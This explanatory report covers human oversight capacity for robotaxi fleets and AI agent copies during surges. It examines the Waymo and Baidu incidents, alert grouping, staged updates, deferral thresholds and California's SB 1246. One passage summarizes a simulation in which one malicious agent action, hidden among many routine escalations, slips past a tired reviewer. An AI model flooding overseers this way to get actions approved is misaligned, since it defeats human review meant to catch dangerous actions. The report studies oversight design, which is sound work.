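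Another company, Zoox, told Markey that it monitors how busy its remote staff are and, if necessary, makes fewer robotaxis available, brings in more people or transfers work to another center. Having fewer cars in service reduces the load on a day that gets busier gradually, but it would help less in a sudden blackout, when the cars that need help are already on the road.

### Cars that could not move in Wuhan

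On the evening of March 31, 2026, at least 100 robotaxis stopped in the middle of roads in Wuhan, China. They belonged to Apollo Go, the robotaxi service of the internet company Baidu. Police began receiving reports at 8:57 pm and sent officers to the scene along with Apollo Go staff, according to Caixin Global's *Baidu's Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026). Nobody was injured.

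The police blamed a "system failure" while the investigation continued, according to Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026). A traffic officer said the doors could be opened, but that some passengers were afraid to step out into heavy traffic and called the police for help. Local media reported that some stayed in the cars for nearly two hours.

Both events affected many copies of one driving system at once, but the cars needed different help from people. In San Francisco, most of the stopped cars still worked and drove on, and those held up at dark signals needed only an answer from remote staff. In Wuhan, the cars could not move. If the fault was in the driving system or its connection to Baidu, as the police's description suggests, more remote agents giving advice would have made little difference. The company needed people to talk to passengers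 and people to go to the cars.

Work on the street takes much longer than a remote confirmation. If 20 crews each took 30 minutes to reach and clear a car, they would need two and a half hours to clear 100 cars. Twenty remote agents who each took 30 seconds per answer would need two and a half minutes to answer 100 requests. These times are assumed, but they show why a planner can't size both groups from one forecast of requests.

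### Later stoppages in San Francisco

After the fireworks on July 4, 2026, dozens of Waymo cars got stuck in heavy traffic near the Presidio, a large park in San Francisco. Some ran out of power and had to be towed, according to The Machine Record's *Dozens of Waymo robotaxis were stranded in heavy post-fireworks traffic*. Waymo attributed the disruption to congestion. An answer from a remote agent can't clear a traffic jam, and if the delay lasts long enough, a car that could have driven on will run out of power and need a tow.

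In a much smaller event in November 2026, several Waymo cars stalled when heavy rain flooded streets in San Francisco (Slashdot, *Several Waymo Self-Driving Cars Stalled in Traffic as San Francisco's Streets Flooded*, 2026). Neither the flood nor the holiday traffic was a regional blackout, so neither tested whether marking a region prevents a surge of requests about dark traffic signals.

A recall the same month suggests that a blackout could still cause trouble for another reason. Hogan's *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* reports that the recall covered how Waymo's cars handle closed freeway lanes and intersections where a person directs traffic. During the 2025 blackout, police had to direct traffic at some dark intersections. Even a car that has information about the outage may need to request help if it can't interpret an officer's signals.

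The recall also shows how much the fleet has grown. *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that the recall covered more than 4,400 cars, compared with the 3,000 that Waymo gave in February. With 4,400 cars, Waymo would need about 100 agents on duty just to keep February's ratio of agents to cars. The 829 cars in the blackout area were equal to about 28% of the February fleet, and the same share of 4,400 would be more than 1,200 cars.

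## How can a surge of AI help requests be made smaller?

A robotaxi company can reduce the number of requests its staff have to answer during a blackout, or the harm done while cars wait for answers, instead of paying hundreds of people to stand by for the next one.

Making a surge smaller can prevent long waits. In the earlier example, 41 people answer help requests for 3,000 copies. Each request takes five minutes, and 30 requests arrive in an ordinary five-minute period. If an event makes 1,500 copies ask at once, the last of them waits about three hours, and the queue takes more than eleven hours to clear.

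### One answer for many requests

Copies in the same situation usually need the same answer. Suppose the 1,500 requests concern ten situations, with 150 copies in each. If the operator groups them correctly, the eleven people who are normally free can answer all ten in about five minutes. Waymo's marking of a blackout region works on the same principle.

The drawback is that a wrong answer now reaches 150 copies. The table assumes that a person answers 2% of requests wrongly.

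| Method | Answers needed | Copies that get a wrong answer, on average | Chance that 150 or more copies get one |
|---|---|---|---|
| A separate answer for each copy | 1,500 | 30 | Almost none |
| One person decides each situation | 10 | 30 | 18% |
| Three people decide each situation by majority | 30 | 2 | 1.2% |

Grouping concentrates wrong answers in a few large mistakes, though on its own it doesn't change their average number. It also saves enough time for the operator to get second and third opinions, which take 150 minutes of work in total instead of 7,500. Those opinions help only if people make different mistakes. If a situation misleads everyone, a majority vote will be wrong too, so the operator might also try an answer on a few copies before applying it to the rest.

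Engineers who run large computer networks face a similar problem, because one fault can set off thousands of automatic alerts. *SkyNet* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a failure at Alibaba Cloud in which half the cables at a data center's internet entry point stopped working. More than 10,000 alerts appeared within minutes. The operators first blamed individual devices and isolated them, which didn't help. The actual problem was congestion, but the operators had missed an alert about it at the start because there were so many others. Recovery took several hours.

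SkyNet, the system Alibaba then built, groups alerts that occur close together in time and in connected parts of the network. It aims to show operators about ten messages instead of 10,000. It also counts each type of alert only once, however many devices send it. When the engineers counted the same type separately for each location, the share of false alarms rose from under 20% to 70%. After Alibaba introduced SkyNet, the median time to bring a failure under control fell from 736 seconds to 147. That comparison is based on about ten failures and has no control group, so other improvements may explain part of the gain.

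Time and place are less useful for grouping requests from copies of an AI model, which may be working for different customers on different continents. The copies may also describe the same problem differently. *A Roadmap towards Intelligent Operations for Reliable Cloud Computing Systems* (2023) notes that one incident can give different customers quite different symptoms, so it links their complaints through the alerts that the provider's own systems produced at the time. An AI operator could likewise group requests by the tool that failed or the website that changed.

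Grouping by cause is still imperfect. Kuang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge-aware Alert Aggregation in Large-scale Cloud Systems*, combined statistics with a language model that had learned from the engineers' written procedures. On data from one large cloud platform, 89% to 92% of the alert pairs their method linked had the same cause, and it linked 88% to 94% of all pairs that did. No competing method got more than 70% of its links right.

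An unrelated alert in a group wastes a little of an engineer's time, but an AI copy in the wrong group gets the answer to a different question and may act on it. If one copy in ten were in the wrong group, 150 of the 1,500 would get such an answer, five times as many as human error alone would affect. A person can reduce this risk by attaching conditions to an answer, such as saying that a car may cross a dark intersection if no police officer is directing traffic. A copy whose situation doesn't meet the conditions would ask again.

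Grouping requests is better than deleting them. *AlertGuardian* (Yu, Mai and colleagues, 2026) removed about 95% of alerts at a large internet company, but many of those alerts were noise, such as those set off by nightly scheduled restarts. A help request usually comes from a copy that can't continue, and discarding the request leaves the copy stuck. The same team's work on the rules that cause needless alerts is more relevant. Their system proposed changes to 1,174 rules, and engineers accepted 375 of them. An operator could review a surge in the same way to find which requests the copies never needed to make.

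### Releasing updates in stages

When an update changes how often copies ask for help, the operator can limit the surge by installing it on a few copies first. The largest share that the staff can handle is

extra requests the staff can absorb / extra requests if every copy had the update

With 41 people, the offered load can rise from 30 to 35 and still leave one standard deviation of safety staffing, so the staff can handle about five extra requests in each five-minute period.

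| Updated copies that ask in each period | Requests if all 3,000 have the update | Largest share to update | Copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 60 | 17% | 500 |
| 3.4% | 102 | 7% | 208 |
| 9.2% | 276 | 2% | 61 |
| 50% | 1,500 | 0.3% | 10 |

The operator doesn't know in advance which row applies, so a cautious first stage has only ten copies. Ten copies normally make about 1.2 requests an hour. If the update doubled that rate, an operator could hardly tell after one hour. After eight hours, the operator would expect about 19 requests instead of 10, a difference of three standard deviations. With a small first stage, the operator therefore needs most of a day to detect a moderate change, but would detect a catastrophic one within minutes.

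Accuracy tests before release may not reveal the change. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a comparison of two systems whose accuracy differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach 76% reliability, the first needed human review for 39.2% of tasks and the second for 29.6%. Replacing the second system with the first would give reviewers about a third more work.

Changes to data and settings need the same caution as new model weights. According to ThousandEyes' *The Top Internet Outages of 2025*, an invalid automated update triggered the June 2025 Google Cloud outage. At Alibaba, errors in network changes caused 16.7% of network failures.

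A staged release tests an update only in the situations that arise during the release. An update that makes cars ask for help at every dark traffic signal would look harmless until the next blackout, by which time every car might have it. A slow release is also risky when the update fixes a dangerous fault, because most copies keep the fault for longer.

### A safe way to wait

A system in a safe waiting state does nothing that harms others while it waits for a human answer. This doesn't reduce the number of requests, but it makes each minute of delay less harmful. In the earlier staffing example with an expected load of 1,000, the best pool had 1,233 people if an unanswered request cost $250 and 1,067 if it cost $10. A waiting state that lowered the cost from $250 to $10 would therefore reduce the number of people needed on every shift by 166.

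Bryant Walker Smith, in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, argues that what a driverless car does while it waits for remote help should affect how regulators and engineers classify it. The standard that defines levels of driving automation uses "minimal risk condition" to mean a stable stopped state that a car reaches when it can't continue. If a car keeps moving safely or reaches such a condition while it waits, Smith considers it level 4, which means it doesn't depend on a person to take over. If it pauses in a traffic lane where a human driver wouldn't, he thinks level 3 is arguably more accurate. For four years, he has also pressed for the standard to set a minimum requirement for what counts as a minimal risk condition.

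A waiting place that is safe for one car may not work for hundreds. Smith notes that some of Waymo's cars blocked others during the San Francisco blackout. If many cars look for a space at the curb at once, some may not find one, and cars that wait long enough run out of power, as some did after the July 4 fireworks.

Software agents have more options. A copy that is writing a program can save its work or continue with a part that doesn't depend on the answer. But it does harm if it stops halfway through changing a database that other people are using. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends connecting each escalation to the state it paused, so that a copy could resume correctly even if the answer came hours later.

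### Which requests should go first?

Suppose 100 of the 1,500 copies cannot wait safely. If the staff answer in order of arrival, those 100 wait an hour and a half on average. If the staff answer them first, they wait six minutes on average and twelve at most, while the other 1,400 wait about six minutes longer. The total waiting time stays the same, but more of it falls on copies that can wait safely.

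The number of requests is a bad measure of urgency. Yang and colleagues describe two simultaneous failures at Alibaba. One affected more devices and produced more alerts, so the operator dealt with it first. The other affected fewer devices but more important customers, and the delay in handling it caused avoidable losses. SkyNet now gives each incident a score that combines its effect on customers with its duration. The score rises with time, so even a minor incident eventually gets attention. By the same logic, one car in front of an ambulance should get help before a group of 150 parked cars.

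Ranking each request separately can also fail when one copy blocks another. Staff may have to move a car that isn't urgent before they can free the most urgent one. Smith speculates that poor systems for sorting, queuing and assigning requests may have made Waymo's delays worse than a shortage of staff alone would have.

The accuracy of a ranking depends on the information used to make it. If the copies estimate their own urgency, an unfamiliar situation may lead all of them to rate themselves as urgent, and the order of the queue then no longer shows which requests need an answer first.

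### Asking less when the queue is long

An operator can also have the AI act alone more often when the staff are busy. Wang and Rachev work out how such a rule should behave. In their model, a controller examines each task as it arrives. The task has a risk score s between 0 and 1, and a higher score means a higher expected cost if the AI acts alone. The state of the system has two parts:

- q, the number of requests that are waiting or in progress
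- θ, the AI's current reliability, which switches at random between a normal level and one or more degraded levels

The controller knows both. If the AI handles the task alone, the expected cost of an error is c(s, θ), which is higher for riskier tasks and for a degraded AI. Asking a person costs a fee, f, and also delays other requests. To put a price on that delay, Wang and Rachev define V(q, θ) as the lowest expected cost of everything that happens from now on, with later costs discounted. One more request in the queue raises this by V(q + 1, θ) − V(q, θ), which they call the shadow price of capacity. The controller should ask a person if

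c(s, θ) ≥ f + V(q + 1, θ) − V(q, θ)

Because errors are more serious at higher risk scores, this rule amounts to a threshold risk score. The controller sends every task above it to a person and leaves the rest to the AI.

Wang and Rachev show that the threshold for asking for help rises with the backlog, because each additional request does more damage when the queue is already long. When the AI becomes less reliable, error costs rise, which favors asking. But the controller also expects many more requests, which raises the shadow price of a place in the queue and favors acting alone. They prove that the threshold falls if the increase in error costs is always at least as large as the increase in the shadow price.

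The table uses the costs from their simulation, where the fee is 2 and an error costs 50s² on average in the normal state and 100s² in the degraded state. The shadow prices are illustrative.

| Shadow price | Threshold, normal AI | Tasks sent to people | Threshold, degraded AI | Tasks sent to people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 66% | 0.14 | 80% |
| 6 | 0.40 | 23% | 0.28 | 46% |
| 14 | 0.57 | 6% | 0.40 | 23% |

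If degradation left the shadow price at 6, the share of tasks sent to people would double, from 23% to 46%. If it also raised the shadow price to 14, the threshold would stay at 0.40 and people would see no more tasks than before, even though each error would do twice as much harm.

No threshold can make up for too few people. If the operator limits the expected loss from errors on tasks the AI handles alone, people must handle at least a certain number of tasks per minute in each reliability state. Wang and Rachev average this minimum across the states, weighted by the time the AI spends in each. If the average is below what the staff can handle, some policy can meet the limit and keep the queue from growing indefinitely, but if it is above, no policy can do both.

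In Wang and Rachev's simulation, ten tasks arrive each minute and five people can each handle 1.2 a minute, so the capacity is 6 a minute (the paper prints 7.5). The AI is degraded 20% of the time. If safety required people to handle 4 tasks a minute in the normal state and 9 in the degraded state, the average would be 0.8 × 4 + 0.2 × 9 = 5, which is within capacity. If the AI were degraded half the time, the average would be 6.5, which exceeds capacity, and no policy could succeed.

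A finite queue can still be very long. With an average of 5 tasks a minute, the queue grows by 3 a minute whenever the AI is degraded. A five-minute spell adds only 15 requests, but a five-hour spell adds 900, and a new request then waits two and a half hours. Short and long spells both satisfy the condition if the AI is degraded for the same share of the time.

The simulation is less convincing than the theory. Wang and Rachev report an average cost of 58.4 for the best fixed threshold and 26.1 for their optimal policy. But with that fixed threshold, the system held only 0.22 requests on average, so the five people were idle about 96% of the time. If the published costs are per minute, as they appear to be, the Erlang C formula gives a cost of about 23 for a fixed threshold of 0.3. That is lower than the cost reported for the optimal policy, so the simulation can't show how much a changing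 threshold reduces the cost.

This model assumes Poisson arrivals, which leave out surges. Its controller also decides on one task at a time, with an up-to-date count of the queue. In a surge, 1,500 copies may check the queue in the same second, find it short and all ask for help. Copies that check a moment later find a very long queue and act without help. An operator would need a central system that admits requests one by one, so that each decision accounts for the previous ones. The model also adds up the harm from errors task by task, but a thousand copies that make the same mistake together may do more than a thousand times the harm of one.

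Lykouris and Weng (2024), in *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation*, propose a rule that suits grouped requests better. They model a social media platform that sends some posts to human reviewers, where the mix of posts and the number of reviewers can vary over time. Their rule sends a post to a person if the expected harm of leaving it to the AI, multiplied by a weight, exceeds the number of similar posts already waiting. If 150 requests about one situation were waiting in an overseer pool, further requests about that situation would need a higher expected harm to reach a person, but a request from a copy with a different problem would not. Only one post arrives in each period of the model, so this paper doesn't cover simultaneous requests either.

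### When human judgment is worth most and scarcest

Asking less often is reasonable when the extra requests are routine. But when many copies of an AI system face the same new situation, they need human judgment most, and people have the least time for each request. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, names oversight that "saturates faster than humans can intervene" as one way systems of AI agents can fail.

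Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, use a queueing model to show how this could reduce checking. A reviewer estimates the chance that an AI's draft contains an error, and checks the draft only if that chance exceeds

cost of the reviewer's time / (speed at which review removes errors × loss from a missed error)

Reviewing one draft delays everything else in the queue, and the total delay grows with congestion. In a worked case, Bartolucci and Vivo made risky drafts more common and left everything else unchanged. The chance of error below which the reviewer skips the check rose from 10.6% to 32.9%. A draft with a 20% chance of error would have received about 19 minutes of review before the change and none after it. The reviewer in this model skips the check because other work is waiting, not because of tiredness or carelessness.

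In Wang and Rachev's model, by contrast, the threshold falls when the AI becomes less reliable, because the same risk score then means a more serious error. In Bartolucci and Vivo's example, each warning sign means what it did before, but more drafts have warning signs, so only the queue changes. A new situation that all the copies face can have either effect. If the copies detect that the situation is beyond their ability, the operator sees many more high-risk requests. If they don't, their confidence stays at its usual level although the risk is higher, and the operator should lower the threshold, but can do so only if somebody notices the problem.

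Tiredness could make the problem worse. In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Turan (2026) took 125 actions that a coding agent might propose, such as deleting files, and labeled 83 of them as needing approval or blocking. He then simulated a reviewer who is perfectly reliable for a certain number of reviews. Each review after that lowers the chance of catching a dangerous action by two percentage points, to a minimum of 20%.

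| Reviews before tiredness begins | Safest share of actions to escalate | Dangerous actions missed at that share | Missed if the agent escalates everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

In this simulation, sending all actions to the reviewer was less safe than sending about two thirds. Turan also hid one malicious action among routine ones. When the system escalated 88% of routine actions, 50 routine actions were enough to give the malicious one a 40% chance of approval. When it escalated only 26%, the reviewer caught the malicious action every time. A surge of harmless requests could have the same effect without an attacker.

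Neither Turan nor Bartolucci and Vivo tested human reviewers. Turan assumed the rate at which reviewers tire, and his simulated reviewer never recovers, so an operator can't use the simulation to decide what share of requests to escalate. He describes the result as a reason to run a human study. Detection tests provide some evidence that selective escalation helps. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* cites a 2025 result in which targeted escalation caught about 15% more true problems than blanket oversight at the same false-alarm rate.

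Grouping requests makes it easier to meet the need for human judgment when that judgment is scarce. If 41 people answered the 1,500 requests separately, each would handle about 37. Under Turan's assumptions, with people tiring after 25 reviews, they would be missing almost a quarter of dangerous requests by the end. If the requests were instead grouped into ten situations, with three opinions on each, 30 people would make one decision each and the other 11 would make none.

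The first answer about a new situation is far more useful than the 150th, because the operator can apply it to every waiting copy. A threshold applied to each request separately doesn't account for this, and in a long queue it could lead all 150 copies to act on the same guess. It would be safer for them to wait until a person had carefully considered one example. Lykouris and Weng build a similar priority into a version of their system that learns from human answers. It reserves a place at the front of the queue for a post whose review would most improve later decisions, and allows only one such post to wait at a time so that learning doesn't use up the reviewers' capacity.

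## Should operators have to staff for the peak?

California lawmakers debated this question in 2026. Senate Bill 1246, by Senator Dave Cortese, originally would have required at least one remote worker for every three robotaxis. The governor signed it on September 30 without that ratio. From July 1, 2028, companies must instead have enough remote staff to respond "immediately" to every request for help.

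### How the bill changed

The March version contained the ratio and a duty to respond immediately to all calls and incidents, according to the Senate Committee on Transportation's *SB 1246* (2026). The ratio was gone by the June version. The text still defined passenger vehicles, although no provision used the definition any longer, according to the Assembly Committee on Communications and Conveyance's *SB 1246* (2026).

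Neither the signed text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 1246* (2026), nor the official digest in CalMatters' *SB 1246* (2026) contains a ratio. But GovBuddy's summary above the text still gives a ratio of one to three and wrongly states that remote assistants must be in the United States. The law requires this only of remote drivers, who steer or brake a vehicle from a distance. Waymo says it has no remote drivers, so its assistants in the Philippines can stay there.

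The new provision has two parts:

- **Communications.** A company must have enough capacity for the largest number of simultaneous remote sessions that it has identified in its own design, hazard analysis and capacity planning.
- **Staffing.** Its remote staff must be able to respond immediately to all calls or incidents for which someone requests their support. The exception is when a wider telecommunications failure, outside the company's direct control, compromises a vehicle's cellular connection.

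Only the communications part mentions a planned peak, so the text, read literally, lets a company size its data links for the surge it expects but requires enough people for any surge.

The exception is narrow and doesn't excuse slow answers during a power failure if the cars can still connect. In the San Francisco blackout, enough cars could connect to overwhelm Waymo's staff.

### One fleet, many ratios

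A regulator can learn little from a ratio of staff to vehicles without also knowing how often vehicles request help, how long each answer takes and how many requests arrive together. The table shows this for a hypothetical fleet of 3,000 cars. The first three rows use the square-root rule with factor 2. The last two add an event that makes half the cars request help at the same moment.

| Requests for help | People needed | Cars per person |
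|---|---|---|
| One per car per hour, 30 seconds each | 35 | 86 |
| One per car per hour, five minutes each | 282 | 11 |
| Four per car per hour, five minutes each | 1,063 | 2.8 |
| As in the first row, plus 1,500 at once, all answered within 30 seconds | about 775 | 3.9 |
| As in the first row, plus 1,500 at once, all answered with no wait | about 1,535 | 2.0 |

A ratio of one to three would put 1,000 people on duty. In the first row, that is almost 29 times as many as the fleet needs, and only 25 of them would be busy on average. In the third row, it is too few, because the offered load is also 1,000 and the queue would keep growing. Keeping 1,000 people on duty around the clock would take about 4,200 employees working 40 hours a week, more than one per car.

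With one person for every 40 cars, roughly Waymo's ratio, the fleet would have 75 people, who could easily handle the ordinary requests in the first row. In the surge, the last of the 1,500 cars would wait about ten minutes if each answer took 30 seconds, and 100 minutes if each took five minutes.

The Senate Committee on Transportation acknowledged that researchers haven't agreed on an ideal ratio of people to vehicles. The recommendations in the studies it reviewed range from one person for every two vehicles to one for every twelve. The committee singled out a recent study, based on experiments with people monitoring simulated vehicles, that recommended one person for every five to seven. According to that study, one person could handle nine under some conditions, but performance might suffer in a surge.

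These figures don't show that Waymo has too few people. Its assistants answer requests without monitoring the cars in between, so on an ordinary day each can cover far more cars than someone who has to watch them. The warning about surges applies to both kinds of work.

### Ratios, time limits and planned peaks

A fixed ratio of staff to vehicles has two advantages. A regulator can check it by counting people and vehicles, without needing the request rates that companies have refused to publish. It also makes the staff grow in proportion to the fleet, which is appropriate if one event tends to affect a constant share of the vehicles. With one person for every three vehicles, every request gets an immediate answer as long as no more than a third of the vehicles need help at once.

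But a ratio doesn't reward a company for reducing requests. Waymo would need the same number of people even if its new way of marking a blackout region prevented every request about dark signals. A ratio would be even harder to apply to software agents, because an operator can start thousands of copies in minutes and stop them before anyone counts them.

A response-time limit lets a company choose how to meet it. California already has one for emergency calls. Since July 2026, a company has had to answer police, firefighters and dispatchers within 30 seconds, whether they call its hotline or use the voice link on a vehicle. If a similar limit covered requests from the cars themselves, a company could meet it by hiring people, grouping similar requests or improving the software.

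A time limit could also make the cars ask less often when they still need help. The staffing duty in SB 1246 applies only when someone requests support, so a car that makes a risky guess instead of asking doesn't trigger it. A regulator that enforced a time limit would therefore also have to check how safely the cars act on their own.

Under a planned-peak rule, a company works out the largest surge it could face and prepares for it. This is the only one of the three rules that deals directly with many vehicles needing help at once. But a company that chooses its own peak saves money by choosing a low one. The peak also goes out of date as the fleet grows, unless the company has to recalculate it.

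### The case for and against a mandate

Supporters of SB 1246 cited incidents on the road. In August 2025, a driverless car got stuck near a grass fire outside Redwood City, and a highway patrol officer took about 30 minutes to get into it and move it, according to *Senator Cortese’s SB 1246 Heads to Governor, Demanding Accountability Over Autonomous Vehicles*, from Senator Dave Cortese's office. Cortese also cited the San Francisco blackout and argued that emergency workers "cannot afford to wait on understaffed remote operators".

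SFMTA's *Revised Proposed Amendments to the California Code of Regulations* (2025), a letter San Francisco's transportation agency sent two days before the blackout, describes a smaller version of the problem. Firefighters at an overturned car near a freeway found as many as five or six driverless cars stopped close by. They couldn't quickly tell whether those cars would stay still, so they had to put up barriers to protect themselves and the injured. Contacting remote staff about each car would have taken time they needed for the patients. One accident can therefore produce several urgent calls to the same company within minutes.

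The economic case for regulation is that a company doesn't pay for most of this harm. In another statement from Senator Dave Cortese's office, the president of SEIU 1021, a public employees' union, argued that companies shouldn't be able to shift the costs of malfunctions onto local governments. In the earlier newsvendor example, if each unanswered request does $240 of public harm on top of the company's own $10 loss, counting that harm raises the best pool size by 166 people.

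That argument supports making companies take account of the harm, but not any particular ratio. The Reason Foundation's *California Senate Bill 1246 would disrupt autonomous vehicle regulatory modernization* (2026) called the one-to-three ratio arbitrary because it wasn't tied to measures such as requests per hour, trip or mile. It also objected that the ratio treated remote drivers and remote assistants alike, even though a person can drive only one vehicle at a time and can advise many in turn. The foundation wanted California to wait and see how the state's other new rules worked.

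The calculation above supports the objection to the ratio. However, average requests per hour alone would also be a poor basis for a regulator's rule. The first and fourth rows of the table have the same ordinary request rate, yet one needs 35 people and the other about 775.

Both sides had money at stake. Labor unions and police and firefighters' organizations backed the bill, while vehicle companies and business groups opposed it. The Assembly Committee on Communications and Conveyance took a middle position on the June version, which had no ratio but kept the duty to respond immediately. It found the staffing requirements "not unreasonable on their face" because stopped vehicles can block public streets.

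### What could "immediately" mean?

The signed law doesn't define the word. The only known upper limit on the size of a surge is the size of the fleet, since every car could need help at once. The table applies four possible readings to the same 3,000 cars, with 30-second answers.

| Reading of "immediately" | People needed |
|---|---|
| No car ever waits, even if all of them ask at once | 3,000 |
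| Every car gets an answer within 30 seconds if half the fleet asks at once | about 775 |
| No car waits if a planned peak of 300 cars asks at once | about 335 |
| 99% of each month's requests get an answer within 30 seconds | 35 |

The most literal reading is three times as strict as the ratio that lawmakers removed, so they probably did not intend it. The monthly percentage is too lenient. With 35 people, the last car in a surge of 1,500 would wait more than 20 minutes, but the company would still meet the 99% target that month because the fleet makes over two million requests.

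The law gives some support for a 30-second limit, since the same section sets that limit for emergency calls. But lawmakers chose a different word for the cars' requests, so a company could argue for a longer limit and a city for a shorter one. Calculating how many people any time limit requires also depends on specifying the size of the surge.

The most workable reading combines a planned peak with a time limit. The company would have to answer within a stated time in any surge up to the peak, and the cars would need to be able to wait safely in any larger surge. The regulator would have to approve the peak, because otherwise a company could plan for 30 cars instead of 300 and meet the rule with 65 people.

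### What the state's regulators require

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which decides whether driverless vehicles may use public roads, adopted new rules in April 2026. The DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) lists the 30-second limit for emergency calls and new standards for the qualifications and training of remote staff, but no minimum number of staff. The DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* explains that the agency dropped a proposal to require an individual permit for every remote assistant after comments that assistants don't drive.

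The DMV can also restrict the size of a company's fleet when public safety requires it. If a company has too few remote staff, this could work faster than requiring it to hire more, because the company can take cars off the road the same day.

The California Public Utilities Commission hasn't set a staffing level either. In August 2026 its staff approved Waymo's expansion into more of Northern and Southern California. San Diego's transit agency had protested, citing the blackout and the risk that stopped cars would block its buses and trolleys. According to the commission's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026), safe operation on public roads is the DMV's responsibility. The staff did ask Waymo how it protects riders during major disruptions, and accepted a description of its incident teams, measures to limit disruption and messages to riders.

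In September, Commissioner Matthew Baker proposed a broader decision that covers airports, new vehicle types and the reinstatement of suspended permits, among other matters. The proposal, *Track 1A Decision* (Baker, 2026), includes no rule on remote staffing.

The DMV therefore mostly decides what "immediately" means. From July 2028, it can't renew a permit or approve a larger operating area unless the company certifies that it complies with the staffing duty, among others. Heavy trucks are exempt from this certification but not from the duty.

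The law's fines don't cover slow remote answers. A court can impose up to $5,000 for each failure to send a technician as the law requires, and up to $10,000 for each commercial vehicle that obstructs emergency work for more than 30 minutes after an official has asked for a technician. These fines give companies more reason to hire people who can move cars than people who answer remotely.

### What evidence could a regulator ask for?

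California DMV's *Order to Adopt* lets the department ask permit applicants for any further information it considers necessary to assess safety. To judge a planned peak, it would need the company's figures for each cause of a surge, such as a blackout, a flood or a faulty update:

- how many vehicles one event could affect, and what share of them would ask for help
- how long an answer would take under those conditions
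- how many people with the right certification could start within a minute, and within an hour
- what the vehicles would do while they waited

Request logs would show whether those figures are realistic. For each request, a log should record when the vehicle requested help, when a person answered and when the vehicle could move again. If the largest number of vehicles that ever waited at once exceeds the planned peak, the plan was wrong.

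Companies will have to give the DMV quarterly records of how fast their technicians respond and how they handle fleetwide failures, stopped vehicles and requests from emergency officials. The law doesn't list among these records how long the cars themselves wait for remote assistants. The SFMTA letter had warned of a similar gap in the DMV's draft rules, under which a car could wait 10, 20 or 30 minutes for a remote answer and the company wouldn't have to report it as immobilized.

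The regulator should ask for figures from the worst hour as well as quarterly averages, because a single bad surge would barely show in an average over millions of ordinary requests.

Emergency calls are far less frequent, so a simple monthly report would be enough to reveal a bad day. In June 2025, San Francisco complained that the draft rules required no data on whether companies met the 30-second limit (SFMTA, 2025). In December, it asked for monthly counts of calls answered within 30 seconds, one minute, two minutes or later. It also suggested that a company with a poor record should have to improve before adding cars or territory.

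A company whose logs cover only quiet months can run a drill to test how it would handle a surge. It could send its staff several hundred recorded scenes of dark intersections at once, without warning, and time the answers. If 75 people should clear 600 half-minute requests in four minutes but take twenty, either the answers take longer than planned or many of the 75 can't handle that type of request. Real cars would also need help during the drill, so the company would have to keep some staff out of it or stop when a real queue formed.

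A drill could also test the other parts of the response. The regulator could measure how long managers take to notice the surge, mark the region and bring in more people. A city dispatcher could call the emergency hotline when the queue is longest.
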